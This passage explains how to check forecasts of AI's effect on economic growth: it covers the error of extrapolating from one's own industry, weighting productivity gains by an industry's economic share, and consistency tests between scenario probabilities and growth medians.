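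Moll and Imas think the main reason for unrealistic growth forecasts is that people extrapolate from their own industry, ahead of wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant mathematics. A programmer whose work has changed completely in two years may assume that everyone else's soon will. Such forecasts tend to draw all their examples from one kind of work. To correct for this, a forecaster can multiply the industry's productivity growth by its share of the economy. If an industry with 5 percent of all spending tripled its productivity in five years, it would add only about 1.1 percentage points a year to economic growth. People in slow-changing jobs can make the opposite error, as when a plumber who sees no robots concludes that AI is hype.

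Capability and growth forecasts can contradict each other. If someone gives the rapid path a 50 percent chance, and severe change on that path a 70 percent chance, their overall probability of severe change must be at least 35 percent, so it can't be 10 percent. A forecast is also inconsistent if it gives a stricter outcome a higher probability, such as making severe change more likely by 2035 than by 2050.

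A forecast can combine large advances in AI with ordinary growth without making the same error. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* calls the economists' answers an apparent paradox, since even their rapid scenario brings less growth than the postwar boom, which averaged about 4 percent a year. Their median forecasts of annual growth in the late 2040s are 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.8 in the moderate and 3.5 in the rapid. Weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, these average 2.6 percent, close to the economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent. Medians don't have to average out, but the close match suggests that the forecasts are consistent with each other. Anyone who thinks they are too low therefore has to dispute the economists' beliefs about the economy.

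A forecaster can run a similar test for 2030 using the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. They enter their beliefs about how many tasks AI will affect, how often people will use it and how much it will save, then compare the model's growth rate with their own forecast. If the model gives 5 percent and the forecaster expects 2 percent, either one of the inputs is too high or the forecaster is assuming an obstacle that the model leaves out, which they should be able to name.
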